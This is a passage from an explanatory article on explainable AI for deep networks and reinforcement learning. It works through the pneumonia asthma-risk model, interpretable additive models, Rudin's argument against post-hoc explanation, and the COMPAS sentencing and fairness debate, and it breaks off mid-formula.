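# Explainable AI for deep networks and reinforcement learning: transparency, trust and fairness

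## What an explanation of a model is, and what it is asked to provide

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a machine-learned model produced an output or why a software agent took an action. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this goal back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a sizeable explanation component. MYCIN worked from rules written by people, so it could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had used. The name XAI is generally traced to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. By then, researchers mostly wanted to explain models that contain no written rules.

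### Deep networks and reinforcement learning

A deep neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The results become the inputs of the next layer. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of explanation methods for such networks, write a unit in essentially this form:

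y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and then z = f(y)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and z the value that the unit passes on.

Suppose a toy network takes a patient's temperature (x₁) and breathing rate (x₂), both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and estimates the chance that the patient has an infection. It has two units in the middle, and the function f keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

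- Unit 1: x₁ + 2x₂ − 1
- Unit 2: −1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.2
- Score: 1.5 × (unit 1) − (unit 2) − 1

Patient A has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5. Unit 1 comes to 0.8. Unit 2 comes to −0.5, so it outputs zero. The score is 0.2, and a final function, which maps any score to between 0 and 1, converts it to a probability of 0.55.

The weights come from training, not from a rule someone wrote about fast breathing. A program repeatedly runs the network on past patients whose outcomes are on record, measures the error in each output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Real networks have thousands to billions of weights. Publishing them all would not explain much because, as Das and Rad remark, knowing a model's architecture and parameters does not make it explainable.

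Reinforcement learning trains an agent without giving it the right answers. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Training favours actions that bring in more reward over the whole run. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action there and following the policy from then on.

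Suppose a corridor has four cells, with the exit in cell 4. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit adds 10, and the policy is always to step right. From cell 2, stepping right leads to the exit in two steps, so its Q-value is 10 − 2 = 8. Stepping left first means four steps in all, so its Q-value is 10 − 4 = 6, and an agent that compares Q-values steps right. Most real systems also count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but these sums leave that out.

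A corridor has few enough states to list, but a video game or a hospital ward has too many. Deep reinforcement learning therefore trains a network to estimate the Q-values or to choose the actions directly, which makes the agent as hard to interpret as the network. Saying that the agent moved right "because 8 is more than 6" is true, but of little use to anyone who does not know what sequence of future steps the 8 stands for. Explaining an action therefore often requires explaining what the agent would have done next.

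### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The usual example is a short decision tree. A model's size matters as much as its type. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2021) ask whether a person could run the model by hand. They observe that a very large set of simple rules fails this test, while a neural network with no hidden layers might pass it.

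When nobody can read a model directly, researchers compute an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. They typically use a second algorithm that probes the trained model and identifies which inputs mattered, or what change to the input would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for a complicated system is another technical layer on top of it.

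A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Das and Rad illustrate the local kind with a doctor who asks of a classifier's result, "Why this decision?" In the toy network, unit 2 passes on zero for patient A, so the score reduces to 1.5x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5, and a change in breathing rate counts twice as much as an equal change in temperature. For patient B, with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6, both units are active and the score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.7, so temperature counts for more than breathing rate. Each formula is an exact local explanation for one patient and wrong for the other. A global explanation would have to give both formulas and specify where each applies. This is easy with two units in the middle but infeasible with millions, so explanation methods either stay local or simplify.

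Simplifying costs faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, has the conflict built into its formula. In Das and Rad's notation it searches for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the network f on inputs close to the case in question, π fixes what counts as close, and Ω measures how complicated g is. A more complicated g can follow the network more closely, and a person will find it harder to read.

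Matching a model's outputs perfectly does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021), in *Explainable AI*, point out that an explanation model can make the same predictions as the original while using different features. Suppose a lender's network relies on postcode, while a simple explanation model relies on income. Where rich and poor people live in different areas, the two models will agree on nearly every applicant. But an applicant who is told that her income was too low has still been given a false reason for the network's decision to reject her.

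### Who is asking

In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor needs an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and the reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) followed one such system for 18 months at a Norwegian hospital, where a team was building software around a network that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The XAI methods the team tried did not give the clinicians satisfactory explanations. A simple graph of the prediction did better, because the clinicians could compare it with their own assessment of the child. The study is some evidence about what doctors ask for, though it covered only three clinicians and nine infants. It provides no evidence about whether explanations improve doctors' decisions,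 because the clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment.

A graph that lets a specialist check a prediction does little for the parents. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) argues more generally that designing for the clinician can shut out the patient, whom the decision affects most. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which classifies people using the EU AI Act's categories, describes patients as an "affected party" who never handle the system but need its decisions to be correct and fair. That need concerns the decision itself, and a well-made explanation may or may not help to meet it.

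Courts must decide who was at fault or whether a decision was lawful. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports that lawyers want to examine a system's inner workings to prevent injury or to determine fault afterward. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists the five audiences named by IEEE P7001, an engineering project for a transparency standard: end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Judges are not on the list, and presumably depend on what the lawyers and experts can present. That evidence may be limited, since *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes that an injured person's lawyer may be unable to audit the system or understand the raw audit data. For a judge, an explanation's faithfulness to the computation matters more than its readability, because a plausible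 but false account could put the blame on the wrong party.

Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions that a person refused a loan might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first can be answered from the model, but the second is about the world and may not be, because a network can predict default quite well from a proxy that has no effect on anyone's ability to repay. An applicant deciding what to do next can use a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to differ. In an example from the same paper, a list of the 100 most important features is useless to an applicant for whom $200 more income would have been enough. But whoever chooses the counterfactual can also use it to hide information. A bank could tell a woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan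 would together have got her approved, without disclosing that being male would also have been enough.

Developers look for faults in a model, so they have the most use for explanations that expose them. Das and Rad describe an image classifier that had learned to rely on source tags and watermarks. An explanation that highlights the tag is very useful to the developer who has to repair the model. Developers can also tolerate far more technical detail than patients can, as well as several competing explanations of one output.

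### Transparency, trustability, and bias and fairness

Das and Rad give three main reasons why research on explanation matters, and define each.

They discuss transparency first, and call a model transparent if it is "expressive enough to be human-understandable". Trustability measures how confident people are that the model will work as intended when real-world conditions change. A model is biased if it gives disproportionate weight to, or leans towards, subsets of the data. Bias can come from prejudice in how people collected the data or from deficiencies in the learning algorithm. A fair model makes impartial and just decisions that favour no population in the data. Gohel and colleagues list much the same aims.

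The survey presents XAI as improving transparency, trust and fairness. These are claims about effects, so evidence can support or contradict them. If an explanation makes a network more transparent, people who have seen it should be better able to say what the network does. If an explanation improves fairness, it should help someone find or remove an unfairness that would otherwise have remained.

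Researchers have seldom tested explanations with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on XAI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases suggesting an evaluation with people, such as "user test" or "human evaluation", and found that 128 had carried one out, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers. This figure is probably too low, because the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned forty radiologists but used none of those phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with real users. They also cite a review of explanation for reinforcement learning in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing. Even by these higher estimates, most methods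 were published without user testing, and some of the tests only asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they found the system explainable.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and users' trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The correlation is statistically significant but weak. Its square is about 0.04, which means that explainability is associated with roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

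Higher measured trust is not obviously better, because trustability in Das and Rad's sense is confidence, and people can be confident in a bad model. A hospital should want calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following its advice when it is wrong is overreliance. Researchers cannot use a trust questionnaire to distinguish calibrated trust from overreliance unless they also record whether the model was right. Atf and Lewis mention an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones, and they take it as a warning about overreliance. They may be right, but if the model had correctly labelled those claims as false, the extra trust was deserved.

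Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and grouped their claims about fairness into seven types, from "XAI helps achieve fairness" to claims that it helps people report unfairness, trace its source or reduce it. Many of the articles do not specify which kind of fairness they mean. Formal fairness is a statistical property, such as equal rates of some outcome across groups, while perceived fairness is an attitude that researchers measure by asking people. Deck and colleagues also show that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Anyone with the decisions and outcomes can compare error rates between groups without explaining any output, and people may understand a model and still consider it unjust. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that post-hoc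 methods using only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair, and that explanations can themselves be a source of bias.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Part of the looseness comes from the word "bias". The bias-variance trade-off is a statistical idea about how prediction errors arise, and it has no built-in connection with how groups are treated. Yet Gohel and colleagues write that this trade-off makes XAI promote fairness, and they define the bias that explanation helps to reduce as the same trade-off.

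Imagine collecting the training data afresh many times, training a new model on each sample, and asking every model about the same person. Statistical bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. For squared error the three add up exactly:

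expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

The sum has no further terms because deviations from an average cancel out and the noise in a new outcome does not depend on the training sample. Later work extended the decomposition to other measures of error, as *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes.

Suppose a person's true risk of some event is 0.30, and a simple model and a flexible one each go through training five times.

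| Model | Five predictions | Average | Bias squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Flexible | 0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |

The simple model's predictions are always about 0.10 too low. The flexible model is right on average, though only one of its five predictions is correct. Bias squared plus variance is 0.01004 for the simple model and 0.02 for the flexible one, so the simple model has the smaller expected error despite its statistical bias. Noise adds the same amount to both models' errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, that amount is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, far more than either model contributes. The trade-off is that giving a model more freedom to fit its data tends to lower its bias and raise its variance.

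The table doesn't show whether either model treats a group unfairly, because all ten predictions concern one person, and unfair bias means systematically worse treatment, or larger errors, for some group of people. A model that put everybody's risk 0.10 too low would have a statistical bias but might not disadvantage any group relative to another. A lender's model could have no statistical bias and no variance, predict correctly that people in a long-neglected district will default more often, and refuse them loans for that reason, which many would call unfair. When errors are larger for one group than another, the gap can itself come from bias, variance or noise, as *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) explains. Terms such as "label bias" can confuse the two meanings, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) warns that "bias" there connotes discrimination, not the statistical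 quantity.

A post-hoc explanation is usually an estimate, so statistical bias and variance apply to it too. LIME fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the case, and another random draw can give another explanation. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment that ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a model of 500 decision trees, trained on breast cancer data, and kept the top five features from each run. Only three features came up consistently. A doctor who ran LIME twice could therefore have seen two different explanations of the same prediction for the same patient.

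Using more altered copies would make the result more stable, though it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. It would not correct an explanation that is wrong on average. For example, a single straight-line formula fitted to patients from both regions of the toy network will generally have weights somewhere between those of the two regions, correct for neither A nor B, and a larger sample only makes that result more consistent. Rerunning a method can reveal instability, but finding a consistent error requires checking the explanation against what the network computes.

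## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted doctors to be able to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 facts about the patient, including age, temperature, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

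The records covered only hospitalized patients, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly. Better data would have required sending patients home at random, which they considered unethical.

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the method also learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight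 to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of the rule would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their death rate.

The asthma rule does not appear in either of the two papers from the 1990s, so the story relies on an account that Caruana, a member of the project, gave some twenty years later. The claim that asthma patients are at much higher risk without hospital care is a medical judgement. It could not be tested on the records because they included no patients treated at home.

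The project's neural network was tiny by today's standards, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, but Cooper and colleagues already considered it a weakness that they couldn't easily inspect a trained network to see what it had learned. Caruana and colleagues write that the team felt certain the network had also learned the asthma pattern. The team could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but rejected the network because it might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, which gives each input a single weight. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing the sign of the weight.

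It is not clear how much accuracy they gave up. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on another pneumonia data set, but the gap was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure, the share of deaths among patients whom a model predicted to survive. All eight methods came within one percentage point of each other. A percentage point matters when the error is often below 1.5%, but none of the differences from logistic regression was statistically reliable. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to confirm those differences.

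The rule-based models were also complex, with an average of 204 rules, too many for anyone to work through by hand. But a doctor could read each rule separately and delete a bad one.

### One curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a model that people can also read and edit piece by piece. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

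Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is a baseline. Each fᵢ is a curve that assigns a score to every value of one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fᵢ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that additive scorecards like those lenders use have a similar form.

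The training program builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only one input. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that have a joint effect. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, made up of 46 single inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Repeating the training on 100 random resamples of the patients produced error bars that show how much each curve varied.

A clinician finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age curve and reads off the score. The score is about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at around 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. Scores are in log-odds, so +0.35 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.35, or about 1.4. The curve has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively link to retirement and the changes in activity and health insurance that come with it. They think a dip above age 100 is probably noise, because few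 patients were that old and the error bars there are wide.

Suppose a 45-year-old with asthma has pneumonia and a normal blood urea level. In the sums below, the baseline and the age score are close to the published values, the other scores are invented, and all remaining terms are zero.

| Term | As trained | Asthma term removed | Asthma curve redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
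| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −3.17 | −2.77 | −2.37 |
| Probability of death | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The last row comes from p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). If a hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk below 5% at home, it would send this patient home because of the asthma term alone.

Both repairs are quick. The program shifts every curve so that its average score over the training patients is zero. A clinician can therefore delete a curve without raising or lowering the predictions overall. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because related inputs such as wheezing could then absorb part of the same pattern. A clinician has to choose the new score from other knowledge, because the data can't show whether zero or +0.40 is nearer the truth for a patient at home.

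### What else the curves revealed

The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern.

The heart-rate curve was also odd because it was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. A check of the data showed that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The database's compilers had entered zero whenever a value was normal or missing, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. A program given real heart rates would have used a part of the curve that was not based on any data.

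The authors tested the same methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

A random forest averages many decision trees and LogitBoost adds them up in sequence, and both are too large to read. The additive models matched or beat both. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from using exact measurements. Logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, and giving the GA2M the same ranges lowered its AUC by about 0.01. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, even though the rejection of one prompted the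 paper.

The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through them all. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms were counts of recent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This local explanation is faithful because it shows the same scores the model adds up to make its prediction. But another misleading term like the one for asthma could easily go unnoticed among thousands, and finding such terms was the reason for wanting a readable model.

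### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models for decisions like these should be interpretable from the start. She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She considers explaining one afterwards dangerous because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead of the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

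This argument is stronger against global explanations than local ones. In the toy network of the previous section, the formula for patient A was exact for that patient, even though it didn't reproduce the whole network. But for a large network, a user would have to trust that the method had found the right formula and know where that formula stops applying.

Rudin also points out that people often need to combine a risk score with information that is not in the data. A doctor using the pneumonia model can see that it has no term for whether anyone at home can look after the patient, whereas someone using a black box may not know which factors the score already includes.

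Many people accept these drawbacks because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On structured data (tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure), she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team could interpret the results, which led them to correct errors in the data, and this improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. The asthma case fits her argument, although correcting the asthma term could make the model look worse on the hospital's own records, where asthma patients did die less often.

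Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, sound and text. An additive model of a photograph would need a curve for each pixel, but the brightness of one pixel is almost meaningless without its neighbours. Pairwise terms would not help much, because recognising a face depends on thousands of pixels together. Single sound samples and single words have the same problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, acknowledges that additive models usually handle only a few interactions, each between two variables. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but replies that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, for example by making them compare a new case with past ones. This is weaker than the interpretability of an additive model, in which a person can read every term.

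Interpretable models can also be expensive to build, because finding the best small set of rules or weights is computationally hard and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. Her argument is persuasive for a model that thousands of patients will depend on, but she concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to build one. Companies that sell predictions also have a financial reason to keep their models secret. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least a duty to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

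Researchers disagree about how often such alternatives exist. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes additive models as performing worse than more complex ones. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2020) compared nine ways of training additive models with a random forest and boosted trees on ten tabular data sets. The best additive models and the boosted trees tied, with an average AUC of 0.866, and the random forest averaged 0.855. But on one set of intensive-care records, the random forest reached 0.860 and the best additive model only 0.835. If each model were given 1,000 pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, the forest would rank about 25 more pairs correctly. The additive models in this test had no pairwise terms, and adding them might have narrowed the gap.

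These results support Rudin's claim that the gap is often absent on tabular data, but they also show that it sometimes exists. A hospital can't use them to estimate what it would lose today by avoiding a deep network, because Chang and colleagues didn't test any deep networks and newer methods for tabular data have appeared since.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues show that a readable model can mislead people about what a system does. They trained additive models to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in a Florida county. One algorithm produced a nearly flat curve for race, which suggests that race made no difference, while another showed a strong effect. The first model had an AUC of 0.745 and the second 0.743, so a court that chose the slightly more accurate one would have seen no sign of racial bias.

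This can happen when inputs carry overlapping information. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, then 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give almost the same predictions, but each of the first two formulas makes the input it omits look irrelevant. The algorithm behind the flat curve picks the most useful input at each step, so it can leave race out and capture the same differences through inputs that correlate with race. A closely related algorithm takes the inputs in turn and spreads the effect among them. Chang and colleagues prefer that version for finding bias, though they admit there's no easy way to judge which model is closer to the true causes.

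They also tested whether the algorithms could recover known curves, by keeping real patients' data but replacing the outcomes with ones generated from known additive models. They scored each algorithm from 0 for the worst match to 100 for the best, and took its lowest score over five sets of generated outcomes. On the 14,199 pneumonia patients, the tree-based method developed from Caruana's scored 40, and a classic method that fits smooth curves scored 3.6. On the real outcomes their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.853 and 0.852, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed that the smooth curves might be badly wrong.

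On intensive-care records, the tree-based method's risk curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors, who treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds and so lower their risk. If they are right, this is the asthma problem again, and it can affect any record of treatment decisions, including those that researchers use to train reinforcement-learning agents. But the tree-based methods also produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 on simulated outcomes that followed a smooth curve. A clinician can't tell from the curve alone whether a dip reflects treatment or the training algorithm.

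All these curves are faithful, because each model computes its predictions from exactly the scores its curves show. They explain the model's output but not why the patients survived, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading them causally. The asthma curve would look the same whether asthma protected people or led to better care. The team recognised the problem because they knew that asthma is dangerous. A misleading curve that agreed with medical expectations would be much harder to catch, and the team reports no test of how many faults clinicians find when they read the curves.

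## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges often receive its risk scores, but neither they nor the defendants can see how it works. It may be no more complicated than the pneumonia model, which let a clinician who doubted its asthma curve inspect and redraw it. COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly Northpointe.

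COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Race is not an input, as *Predictably unequal* points out, though some inputs correlate with it. The software produces scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

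Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, take the formula for the violence score from the company's own documentation. In slightly tidier notation it is:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The w's are weights, and the last three inputs are totals from groups of questions. The software then converts the raw score to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. Anyone who had the weights and the scoring rules for the questions could compute the raw score with a calculator. The company treats those details as a trade secret, so COMPAS is opaque even though it doesn't contain a deep network.

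### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentencing report included COMPAS scores rating him high risk on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The judge told him COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the score. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

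Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that a judge who sees a COMPAS score doesn't know whether the software has compared the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The case reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, whose ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), addresses three arguments that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

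Loomis argued first that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he and the judge had seen the same report. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. That transparency is limited, because a defendant can correct the number of arrests but can't find out how much the error changed his score, or object that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

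He also argued that the score describes a group, while a sentence must fit the individual. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process, but held that considering the score alongside other evidence gives the judge more complete information.

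Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The two sides could not agree on how, because the method is secret. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state believed that the software compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court ruled that using gender makes the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which side was right.

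No justice dissented. Judges in Wisconsin may consider COMPAS, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis lost because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That statement is weak evidence that the score didn't affect the sentence, since it is hard to know what you would have decided without a number you had already seen.

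The court did not order the company to disclose the formula. Instead, it required any pre-sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- The company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
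- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low in a particular case. The court expected the warnings to help judges give the score the right weight, which is a claim about calibrated trust, but it cited no evidence for this.

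Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The company had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it, even though, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

Other states had already gone further than Wisconsin. According to the ruling, Kentucky law required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk assessment, and Pennsylvania law called for a risk tool to help determine sentences. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation, reports that judges and parole boards increasingly relied on risk scores over the previous decade, including for the length of a sentence, which is one of the uses Wisconsin's court ruled out.

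### ProPublica's error rates

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published a test of COMPAS that did not require the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend.

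| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low score, and it was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

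Equivant objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. It argued that a medium or high score meant about the same thing regardless of the defendant's race, and the last row of ProPublica's own table supports this.

ProPublica also applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly, which left too many reoffenders in the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the mistake does not explain the racial gap in those rates. The gap is also not evidence that anyone received a longer sentence, because ProPublica compared pretrial scores with later arrests.

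The data are also relevant to the gender dispute in Loomis. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. A high score therefore meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, as one would expect if the software compares women only with other women.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims follow from the same arithmetic:

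FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The base rate p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. A tool has predictive parity if its PPV is the same for every group, which is the kind of fairness the company defended.

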